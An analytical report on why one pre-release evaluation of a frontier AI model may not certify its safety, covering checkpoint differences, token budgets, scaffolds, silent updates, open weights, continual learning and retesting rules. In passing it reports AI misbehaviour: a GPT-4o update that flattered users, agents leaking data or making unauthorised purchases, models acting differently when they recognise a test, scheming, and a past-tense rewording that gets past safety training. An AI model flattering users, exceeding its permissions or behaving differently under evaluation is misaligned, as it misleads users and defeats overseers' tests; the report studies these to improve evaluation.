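A checkpoint can score higher than an earlier one and still be a worse starting point for the next stage of training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in pre-training and gave each the same instruction training, with three runs per checkpoint. Later checkpoints always did better before this training, but afterwards the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions.

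Their explanation is that longer pre-training makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. They tested this by adding random noise to small models they had trained themselves. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. The gains from pre-training outweighed this damage at first, but not after a certain point.

OLMo's public checkpoints come from one run in which the size of the weight updates fell over time, so later checkpoints differed in more than the amount of text they had seen. Springer and colleagues avoided this problem in their own small models by completing the full schedule of update sizes for each amount of text, and the effect remained. But these models had at most 90 million parameters, and the researchers did not see the effect in OLMo-7B trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

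### What carries over to frontier models

When a task requires many correct steps in a row, a small gain in a model's reliability on each step can greatly increase how often it completes the task. This is true for models of any size, including frontier models. Frontier models' test results are also noisy when testers use few attempts.

Pre-training scores may also be unstable in frontier models, since Nishida and colleagues found that stability did not improve with size up to 13 billion parameters. But government testers and partners usually receive models after post-training, and neither study of pre-training scores measured how much frontier checkpoints vary at that stage.

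The evidence gives some reason to expect larger models to forget less. The 9B coding model kept skills that the 4B model lost, and OLMo-7B did not show the decline seen in OLMo-1B. Among the open reasoning models that Li and colleagues examined, those with 32 billion parameters had still lost 6 to 7% of questions on average, compared with 8 to 16% for those with 1.5 billion.

These numbers are hard to apply to frontier models, mainly because those models get far more reinforcement learning, on a much wider range of tasks. Bian and colleagues ran 500 steps on one kind of question, and each training run used a single machine with eight processors. More training gives a model more chances to gain skills and to lose them, while a wider mix of tasks may help it keep the old ones. We therefore cannot predict from the open studies how many points a frontier model would gain from another week of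 reinforcement learning, or even be sure that its score would rise.

Developers can also avoid some of the declines by choosing which checkpoint to release. Liu and colleagues could have released the 4B model's step 250 checkpoint instead of a later one. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether the released version of a frontier model came from a peak, a plateau or a point where the score was still rising.

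## What changes after the test: new tools, further training and updates

A released model's weights stay the same until the developer replaces them, but people keep finding ways to get better results from the model. They can let it work for longer or give it better software. They can also train it further if the developer has published the weights. The developer may also replace the weights without changing the model's name, and the published scores may then describe a version that users no longer receive.

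### Longer attempts with the same weights

In April 2026, AISI plotted the average number of steps of "The Last Ones" that nine models completed as they used more tokens. Seven of the models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and models kept making progress as the budget grew. For four of those seven, the results above 10 million tokens are less certain because they come from only five attempts per model.

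*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found a more mixed pattern among five models on the same range. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stopped improving, probably because the remaining steps were beyond its ability. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had also stopped improving, but at a much more advanced stage of the attack. A higher token limit would therefore help only some models, and testers need long attempts to find out which.

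Shorter security tasks show the same effect. In a study by AISI and Irregular, about 8% of the tasks were solved only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If that pattern continued, matching the gain from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would require another twentyfold increase, to a billion tokens.

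Longer tasks also need more tokens. From the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI estimated that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens (a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0). A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers a model's estimated time horizon. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. The 14-hour estimate is unreliable because the longest task AISI had in May was 12 hours.

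Larger budgets help more in some subjects than in others. The table shows average gains across six models when the limit rose from the top of the range typical of published tests.

| Test | Typical limit, tokens | Higher limit, tokens | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
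| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the starting token limits were already generous. But on HealthBench, even a 600-fold increase made almost no difference. AISI suggests that more tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack. Models can do this readily in offensive security, so a score from a short attempt is especially likely to understate their ability there.

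An attacker can also divide a token budget among several short attempts. That worked best on the medical and academic questions, and worst on tasks where each action builds on earlier ones. On "The Last Ones", which no model completed with fewer than 30 million tokens, ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would probably all have failed, even though together they would use as many tokens as one full-length attempt.

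The number of tokens attackers can afford also changes over time. A token limit that seemed extravagant at release can become cheap to reach as prices fall, or as newer models finish the same work for less money, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy.

### Better tools, prompts and cheap fine-tuning

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that people could greatly improve a finished model. The paper compares very different improvements by how much extra computing power in training would have raised the score by the same amount. If a model trained with computing power C reaches a certain score with the improvement, and a model without it would need C′ to reach that score, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′ ÷ C.

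One example was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so learning to use tools improved Toolformer's results on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training computing power would have. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computing power as Toolformer's original training.

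Most of the improvements in the survey raised performance as much as a more than 5-fold increase in training compute would have, and some matched an increase of more than 20-fold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Some methods needed no fine-tuning but made the model more expensive to use. Asking a model to reason step by step, for instance, matched a more than 9-fold increase in training compute on many tests and made each answer about ten times as expensive.

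Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were also often narrow. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at that skill and none on many other language tests. The figures also don't apply to current models, because developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools. Adding those techniques after release therefore helps much less than it did in 2023.

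In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how far an attacker could improve a security agent on a small budget. They built the agent from an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and existing agent software. It succeeded on 58% of first attempts at 36 test tasks from a competition for high-school students. The hypothetical attacker then had eight hours on a single H100 processor, costing less than $36, to improve the agent without help from human experts or stronger models.

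The researchers tried five improvements:

- more attempts at each task
- more rounds of commands within an attempt
- having the model rewrite its own prompt after a failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successes
- having the model redesign its scaffold

The best result was more than 40% above the baseline in relative terms, which implies a success rate above about 81%. Rewriting the prompt after each failure helped most.

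Much of this gain depends on repeated attempts. The baseline counts only first attempts, but the improved score counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. That is a fair measure for an attacker who can practise on a private copy of a program, but it overstates what an attacker could do to a live system, where a failed login may lock the account or alert a defender. Attackers of live systems have to improve the agent beforehand, and fine-tuning it or redesigning its scaffold quickly uses up a small budget.

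Fine-tuning took surprisingly little data. After five passes over 33 successful attempts, the model did better than the original on new tasks, regardless of the number of attempts allowed. Ten passes made its solutions less varied, so repeated attempts helped less.

The tasks in this experiment were easy and the model is now old, so the 40% figure is weak evidence about a frontier model in 2026, but the method is still useful. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers keep increasing the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and publish evidence that it has. The source of the gains is harder to identify for frontier models. In their joint study, AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, but AISI could not say precisely how much of this was due to the models and how much to the scaffold.

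A model's instructions can also change how it behaves. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm, such as leaking data or making an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. For Astra, the rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. The default set-up includes the policy, so a safety result from that set-up may not hold for someone who runs the model without it.

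### Updates under an unchanged name

Developers often offer the same model under two kinds of name. A dated name, such as "GPT-4-0613", refers to one version, in this case from 13 June 2023. A general name, such as "GPT-4", can point to whichever version the developer currently recommends. A company that builds on the general name automatically gets improvements and any new faults, possibly without notice.

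*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks, which was possible because OpenAI kept both versions of each model available. In one task, the researchers asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told the model to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

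The June version of GPT-4 had stopped showing its working. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, and it called nearly every number composite. Half the numbers were prime, so always answering "composite" would score 50%. The June version would have scored close to zero on a list of primes alone and close to 100% on a list of composites.

When the researchers asked the questions without telling the models to reason step by step, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. So about 24 of the 33 points it lost on the original task were lost because the step-by-step instruction no longer helped. Users who relied on that instruction got worse answers, but the June version might have done much better with a prompt that made it write out its reasoning. The result is good evidence that the model's behaviour changed, but much weaker evidence that it lost ability.

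The scoring also affected GPT-3.5's measured improvement. The March version tended to answer "No" before working through the problem, so it could be marked wrong even when it then reasoned its way to the right conclusion. The June version usually gave its answer last.

Comparing two dated versions of a service can't show when it changed or how often it changes. *ChatLog* (2023) instead put questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT in monthly and daily rounds. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of its results, most shifts on common benchmarks were below 5%. A service can therefore look stable on broad tests and still change sharply on a particular task.

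OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began reversing it on 28 April because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that had limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

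OpenAI had tested the update, but not for the behaviour that went wrong. Repeating the original capability tests after every update would catch a large increase in hacking skill, for example, but could easily miss a change in how the model treats its users.

The clearest case from 2026 is Mythos Preview, whose newer checkpoint kept the same name. OpenAI's models can also change after launch, which is one reason the Astra card's figures for older models may differ from those in earlier cards. OpenAI says its policies, graders and test data change over time too. If an older model's score differs between cards, outsiders can't tell whether the cause is an update, a new grader or chance.

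### What the Astra change log records

OpenAI lists six changes to the GPT-6 Astra card between 9 and 29 September 2026, and none of them describes new weights for Astra. OpenAI corrected the health scores, updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. It also removed a chart, explained some results more cautiously and added information about two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

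The last entry covers "dots", always-on agents that use GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI describes them as built on existing model and agent capabilities. Even if the weights are identical, an agent that runs continuously has opportunities that a model answering one request at a time doesn't, and the original test results may not cover them.

Scores can also change when only the scoring rule does. In its health tests, OpenAI deducts points for answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points for shorter ones. GPT-5.5's score on the test for clinicians is 57.2 before this adjustment and 51.8 after it. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Terra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.1 points before the adjustment, and the two are tied after it.

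### Three reasons for a different score

The table separates three reasons why a new result under the same model name may differ from an old one.

| What changed | Examples | Effect on what people can do | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | GPT-4 between March and June 2023; the GPT-4o update; the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint | They may gain or lose abilities, even with the same tools | Give both versions the same test with the same tools |
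| The means of using it | A new scaffold; a better prompt; cheaper tokens; always-on agents | They may get more out of the same weights | Test one version with the old and the new tools |
| Only the measurement | Astra's corrected health scores; updated alignment tests; the adjustment for answer length | None | Rescore the old answers, or give the old version the new test |

A higher token limit can belong in either of the last two rows. If attackers could already afford 50 million tokens when testers stopped at 2.5 million, a longer test only reveals a risk that already existed. The risk has grown if attackers couldn't afford that many tokens then but can now.

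Several things often change at once, such as a model's weights and its tools. Testing the old version with the new tools helps separate their effects. Suppose the old version succeeds on 30% of tasks with the old tools, and the new version succeeds on 60% with the new tools. If the old version reaches 50% with the new tools, the tools account for 20 points of the 30-point gain. The other 10 come from the new weights, including any greater skill at using those tools. This check only works while the old version is available, and for a closed model the developer decides how long that is.

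### Models that anyone can modify

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. This solves the problem of silent updates, because users can keep the exact version that testers had and repeat the test years later. But afterwards the developer can't recall the model, limit how many tokens people use or make them keep the filters that block dangerous requests. Other people can also fine-tune the model and publish the result under a new name.

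Modifying a trained model costs much less than training one from scratch. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4. Fine-tuning at 1% of that price would cost $500,000. Some methods in their survey needed less than 0.01%, which would be under $5,000. Many more people can afford those sums, although the figures exclude the cost of skilled staff.

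Further training doesn't always make a model more dangerous. Some small models forget earlier skills as they learn new ones, and too much fine-tuning made the security agent's solutions less varied. But an attacker can choose which modified copy to use, so the most dangerous copy matters more than the average one. A developer can fine-tune the model itself before release to estimate how dangerous it could become, but others may later find more effective methods. Wei and colleagues note that US liability law could require developers to consider foreseeable modifications.

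### Models that learn during use

So far, deployed models generally don't learn from their users. A chatbot may remember someone's name or look up a document, but it does this by adding text to the model's input, and the weights stay the same. In continual learning, the weights change as people use the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that a test result would then start going out of date as soon as the model entered use.

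The essay imagines a coding assistant that learns from its conversations. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gradually gets better at exploiting those flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request, and many have good reasons. If the model learns to please users, it may start refusing less often, even though nobody meant to weaken its safeguards. Safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so new learning could overwrite it.

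Such a change would be hard to undo because there is no reliable way to remove one harmful lesson from a model's weights. An operator can delete a harmful document from the model's memory, but memory also carries risk, since useful notes from earlier work could make an agent more capable without any change to its weights.

The essay contains no measurements, and its author said in January 2026 that continual learning had not yet arrived at scale for frontier models. But the mechanism is plausible, because Wei and colleagues changed a model's performance with 33 examples, and a popular assistant could learn from far more than that in a day.

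Such a model could also learn from the tests, so testing it more often might teach it to recognise them and behave more cautiously than it does with ordinary users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that researchers could instead check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, but says mature tools for this don't exist. Testers could also save a copy of the weights and test it with learning switched off, but the model in use would continue to change.

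## What a single evaluation can and cannot certify

A developer that releases a model because it scored below a capability threshold is relying on four premises:

- The tested checkpoint represents the released model.
- The test brought out the checkpoint's real ability.
- A score below the threshold means that the risk is below it too.
- All of this stays true while people use the model.

If the developer were 90% sure of each of the four premises, and the premises were independent, it could be only about 66% sure that all four are true. If a premise fails, the model may still be safe, but the test is no longer good evidence that it is.

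Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote a template for an argument of this kind about hacking, which developers could fill in for their own models. They call it an inability argument because it claims the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. They chose this type because it is the simplest and because developers already rely on it, often without saying so. They don't claim a completed template would guarantee safety.

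### The checkpoint and the released model

Several findings suggest that evaluators should not assume any late checkpoint is an adequate substitute for the released model. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed a range that the earlier one could not. OpenAI tested o1 for dangerous capabilities on a near-final checkpoint that followed instructions less well than the released model. A small open coding model lost 8.6 percentage points in 200 training steps. However, Anthropic found that the earlier checkpoint it used for human trials and the released Mythos Preview scored similarly on automated tests.

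Applying an evaluation's result to the released model is safest when the developer tests the release candidate itself. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing a model that is the same as the released one or very similar to it. Google DeepMind also applies results to models that don't exist yet. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below an "alert threshold", Google DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level of capability. That assumption is reasonable only if the alert threshold is low enough to allow for all capability gains before that test.

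### Whether the test brought out the ability

In the original version of CyberSecEval 2, a test of hacking skill, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. That score would have counted as safe under almost any threshold. Barnett and Thiergart report that a new scaffold, Project Naptime, raised the score to 71% on the first attempt and 100% over several attempts, with no change to the model.

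Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled way to know when they have reached a model's limit. A model that narrowly fails every part of a task might also learn what it lacks from material in its prompt. Developers can also miss abilities through simple oversights. Late in its testing of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found some that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

To assess misuse risk, testers only need to find more of a model's abilities than attackers will. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably do this against amateurs but perhaps not against a state with specialist staff. They consider the problem much harder for a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no human tester discovered. A model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release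 by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by making the test resemble real use.

### From a score to a risk

Goemans and colleagues connect scores to risk in three steps. The developer first describes how the harm could happen, including an attacker, a method and a target. For example, someone without technical training might use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for the skills involved, such as capture-the-flag tasks. Finally, the developer has to show that the model does not let this person perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next most skilled type of attacker. Each step needs its own evidence, such as evidence that the tasks predict success in real attacks.

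To keep the work manageable, the template starts with the easiest attacks, on the assumption that a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. This assumption is less reliable for AI than for people. As AISI points out, models struggle with some tasks that humans do quickly, and they easily complete others that humans find hard.

Evaluation results can support a claim about a model's test performance more strongly than a claim about its abilities in real use, as the external review of Google DeepMind's safety case shows. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. To do so, the company reasoned, the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic understanding of its own situation, and tests showed it lacked at least one of these.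 Barrett and colleagues judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on these kinds of tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither involved stealth. The CrowdStrike case is the better counterexample because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

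The reviewers set out to find reasons to think the model unsafe. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in a release decision or published it only as research, but their distinction between performing poorly on a test and being incapable in real use applies either way.

A score can also overstate risk. AISI's early ranges had no active defenders, so a completed attack there doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. Models that score low can still be dangerous if attackers combine them. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of pairing a model that is good at ideas with one that is good at carrying them out, where each would fail a test alone.

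Tests that resemble ordinary use can help detect everyday harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes error-prone models that matched more reliable ones on benchmarks, which implies that some harms appear only in deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes running a new model on a representative sample of past user conversations, and reports that this generally works better than traditional tests. The paper still recommends traditional tests for rare, severe harms, which are the harms that capability thresholds mostly cover.

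### How long the conclusion lasts

New tools, cheaper tokens, further training and silent updates can all make a result out of date. As one remedy, the Frontier Model Forum suggests treating a result as valid for a limited time. Google DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for "immediate successors" released within four months. Barrett and colleagues object that Google DeepMind did not tie this limit to anything measurable. They add that developers are working to improve some of the skills that the model lacks according to the safety case, since planning and understanding its own situation also make a model more useful.

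*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on AI safety cases because, unlike established safety-critical industries, it rarely treats them as tools for managing risk throughout a system's life. The criticism applies less to Goemans and colleagues. They accept that no test can cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so their template requires evidence that the developer will watch for new attacks, revise the safety case and respond effectively. They also say that a safety case for open weights may need to cover risks further in the future, because the developer can't withdraw the model.

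### Why success and failure carry different weight

A model that completes an attack during an evaluation has shown that it can, but a failure may only be due to a poor prompt, too few tokens or too few attempts. Barnett and Thiergart therefore conclude that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound.

How strongly a failed test suggests that a model lacks an ability depends on how likely the test was to succeed if the model had it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example in which a testing method succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Each independent failure then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine, so a tester who began with even odds would put the probability of danger at 10% after one failure. If the method succeeded against only half of dangerous models and still 10%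 of safe ones, the same failure would leave that probability at about 36%. A method that succeeds equally often against dangerous and safe models provides no evidence.

These rates are illustrative, and testers of a new model rarely know the real ones. They also can't make up for a weak method by repeating it. If the scaffold lacks a tool that the attack requires, every attempt will fail.

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, also shows that a clean result can be strong evidence about how often a model misbehaves. Suppose testers want to know whether a model gives harmful answers at rate p or at half that rate. If they see no harmful answers in n independent trials, they should multiply the odds of the higher rate by

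[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

After 520 clean prompts, the odds that the true rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only about 1.3. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half of it, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds.

A clean result is useful for common harms but nearly useless for very rare ones. Kaur adds that it is also weak evidence about whether any method could get the model to produce the harm. A harmful answer that testers can reproduce is much stronger evidence on that question. If the chance of a false positive is 1%, such an answer multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 100.

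Failure can be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability, and Barnett and Thiergart go too far if they mean that it never is. A model that fails beginner hacking tasks even when tested with many prompts and scaffolds is very unlikely to be an expert hacker. Their argument is most convincing close to a threshold, where a better tool or a little more training could change the result.

Testing an early checkpoint can therefore show that a model has crossed a threshold, but it can rarely show that the finished model will stay below it. Testers have to rule out cheating and answers memorised from training before accepting a positive result, and later training can weaken a skill. But a developer that has seen the ability once has good reason to assume that the released model has it too, unless further tests show otherwise.

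AISI's April results fit this pattern. The finding that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks still stood after tests of the newer checkpoint, but that checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one had failed to complete.

### A 50% rule applied to Mythos Preview

Suppose a policy treats a model as below the threshold if it completes "The Last Ones" in fewer than half of its attempts. The earlier checkpoint, with three completions in ten attempts, would pass, and the newer one, with six, would fail. This example uses numbers to make the problem easier to see. AISI and Anthropic use no such rule, and Goemans and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in words because they think numerical ones suggest more precision than current methods can deliver.

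Neither verdict is secure, because a true rate of 50% lies inside both checkpoints' 95% confidence intervals.

A stricter policy could require the upper end of the interval to be below 50%. With ten attempts, a checkpoint would then pass only if it completed at most one, because two completions give an upper end of about 51%. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint, whose interval reaches about 60%, would fail.

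The policy could instead set a safety margin. With a 25-point margin, a checkpoint passes only if it scores below 25%, or at most two completions in ten, so the earlier checkpoint again fails. With a 10-point margin, it would pass. The result therefore depends on the size of the margin, which someone has to choose and justify.

The stricter rules also stop many checkpoints that really are below the threshold. The table shows how often a checkpoint would pass each rule with ten independent attempts.

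| True completion rate | Passes if score is below 50% | Passes with a 25-point margin | Passes if upper end is below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99% | 93% | 74% |
| 20% | 97% | 68% | 38% |
| 30% | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| 40% | 63% | 17% | 5% |
| 50% | 38% | 5% | 1% |
| 60% | 17% | 1% | 0.2% |

A checkpoint with a true rate of 60% should fail, but the simple rule passes it about one time in six. The rule on the upper end almost never passes it, but raises a false alarm 85% of the time for a checkpoint with a true rate of 30%, compared with 62% for the 25-point margin and 15% for the simple rule.

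Whether frequent false alarms are acceptable depends on what the developer must do after a failed test. They matter little if it only has to run more attempts, but if it has to delay the release by months, they are a serious burden, and staff may start looking for ways around the rule. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than doing an unnecessary test.

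More attempts reduce both kinds of error. With 50 attempts, a checkpoint would pass the rule on the upper end if it had 18 or fewer completions. A checkpoint with a true rate of 30% would then raise a false alarm about 14% of the time, and one with a true rate of 50% would pass about 3% of the time. At $80 per attempt, the test would cost $4,000 per checkpoint.

### What a safety margin can cover

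More attempts give a more precise estimate of the tested checkpoint's rate, but they don't show how later training changes it. Suppose the true rates of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints were exactly 30% and 60%. With a thousand attempts, the earlier checkpoint would almost certainly pass even the strict rule, and that result would be correct, but the newer one would still be above the threshold.

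To allow for a 30-point rise, the developer would have to show that the earlier checkpoint's true rate was below 20%. At 95% confidence, that would take at least 14 attempts, all of them failures. A developer could use changes between its own past checkpoints to estimate how large a rise to allow for, but outsiders rarely see those figures.

A margin on completed attacks gives no protection when the first score is zero. On "Cooling Tower", the earlier checkpoint never completed the attack, so it would have met any margin. If being able to complete that attack at all is dangerous, testers need a measure that rises sooner, such as the number of steps completed or success on easier versions of the task.

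Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways in which early signs of danger can fail as warnings. The gap between the sign and the danger may be so small that the model crosses it between two tests. Or the sign and the danger may appear together, for example because one improvement in training or elicitation produced both. More frequent tests or a larger margin can address the first problem, but more frequent tests can't solve the second, because the sign doesn't appear before the danger.

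### The case for testing once

Developers have good reason not to repeat every test on every checkpoint. Human trials and expert probing take weeks, and the external review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people about four person-months in total.

Late changes to a model are often small. That is a good argument for testing only once if the model is far below the threshold, but not if it is close to it. The developer also has to show that the change was small, which requires at least a quick test of the final version.

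Another defence is to test the most capable checkpoint and use its results to represent the rest, much as Anthropic reports the highest score from several checkpoints on some of its tests. But a developer has to test several checkpoints to find the most capable one, and it may be a different checkpoint for hacking than for biology. The method also covers only checkpoints that already exist. AISI could not have tested the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint before Anthropic provided it.

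The best defence is to make the decision depend less on the score. Anthropic says it is hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview crosses its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. It therefore gave the model real-time classifiers and restricted who can be exempt from them, as it would for a model that had crossed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers that set up safeguards strong enough for the whole range of plausible results and continue detailed tests during a limited release. An unnoticed gain between checkpoints then matters much less, as long as it stays within that range.

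The developer then needs evidence that the safeguards work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that simple rewording, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense, can get past safety training. Classifiers on a developer's service also offer no protection once someone has stolen the weights or the developer has published them. Strong safeguards also refuse some legitimate requests, such as a biologist's harmless question. A developer could reasonably accept these refusals for a few severe risks, but it would be relying on its safeguards and not on a finding that the model is below the threshold.

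The first test of Mythos Preview was enough on its own because it found the danger. AISI reported the first completed attack on "The Last Ones" and urged organisations to improve their basic security, and Anthropic had already limited the release to partners. Nothing public suggests that the newer results would have led to a different release decision.

The evaluation could easily have missed the clearest sign, a completed network attack. A checkpoint with a true completion rate of 30% fails five attempts in a row about 17% of the time, and AISI gave several other models only five attempts at the full token limit. Had every attempt failed here, the high score on expert capture-the-flag tasks would still have been a reason for concern.

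## Rules for when a model must be tested again

A test result becomes less reliable as a model and its uses change, so developers and lawmakers have tried to specify which changes call for a new test. The table compares the main kinds of re-evaluation trigger.

| Trigger | When a new test is due | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective computing power | After a set increase, such as fourfold | Misses much of what post-training adds |
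| Elapsed time | After a set interval, such as six months | A model can change a lot within the interval |
| Major update | When a new version is materially more capable | Someone has to notice the gain first |
| New deployment setting | Before the developer allows fine-tuning or publishes the weights, for example | Misses changes to the weights alone |
| Incident | After harm or a near miss | Comes after the danger has appeared |

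A retesting rule based on a fixed number leaves a developer little room to argue that no test is due, but a large change may not trigger a test if the number doesn't measure that kind of change. Rules based on judgement can cover any change, though the developer usually makes the judgement. Since 2023, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved from fixed numbers towards judgement.

### The early numerical rules

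In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing a model for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including partway through training. It also committed to testing every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The policy applied to every checkpoint, because a model needed stronger protection if it was dangerous at any stage of its training.

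Anthropic combined the fourfold interval with a safety margin. It aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. If a model narrowly avoided triggering the warning and its effective compute then grew fourfold before the next test, it would still be a 1.5-fold increase (6 ÷ 4) away from that level, so training could continue during the test.

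Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, published in May 2024, set a wider interval. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It estimated that a sixfold increase meant a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. The alarm was meant to sound at least a sixfold increase before the dangerous level, so the minimum margin was no larger than the interval. A model that narrowly avoided the alarm could reach the dangerous level just as the next test was due. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had the shortest interval, a twofold increase.

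In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it soon missed the three-month deadline, finishing one round of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence.

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Testing less often in order to test more thoroughly is reasonable if progress is slow, but a fixed interval allows more change as progress speeds up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every eight months, which would mean about 1.7-fold growth in six months. Its later estimate of 4.7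 months would mean about 2.4-fold growth over the same interval.

### What effective compute leaves out

Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. If a new method gets the same result from half the computing power, a model trained with it has twice the effective compute of one trained with the same computing power and the old method.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines an increase of K as an improvement in a pre-trained model equivalent to multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. To calculate K, a developer needs a curve that relates performance to computing power. In a simple version, the model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls with computing power C as L = A × C^(−α), where A and α are constants estimated from earlier models. The increase between two models is then

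K = (L_old ÷ L_new)^(1/α).

If α is 0.05, for example, a fourfold increase corresponds to a fall in loss of only about 7%.

Post-training changes what a model does with its knowledge, often without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Two checkpoints that share the same pre-training have the same pre-training loss, so K is 1 and the trigger is not met, no matter how much reinforcement learning one of them has had since. A developer could instead calculate K from the finished model's scores on security tasks, but would need to know how those scores rise with computing power. The method would also fail once the tasks were too easy, as Anthropic's capture-the-flag challenges were for Mythos Preview.

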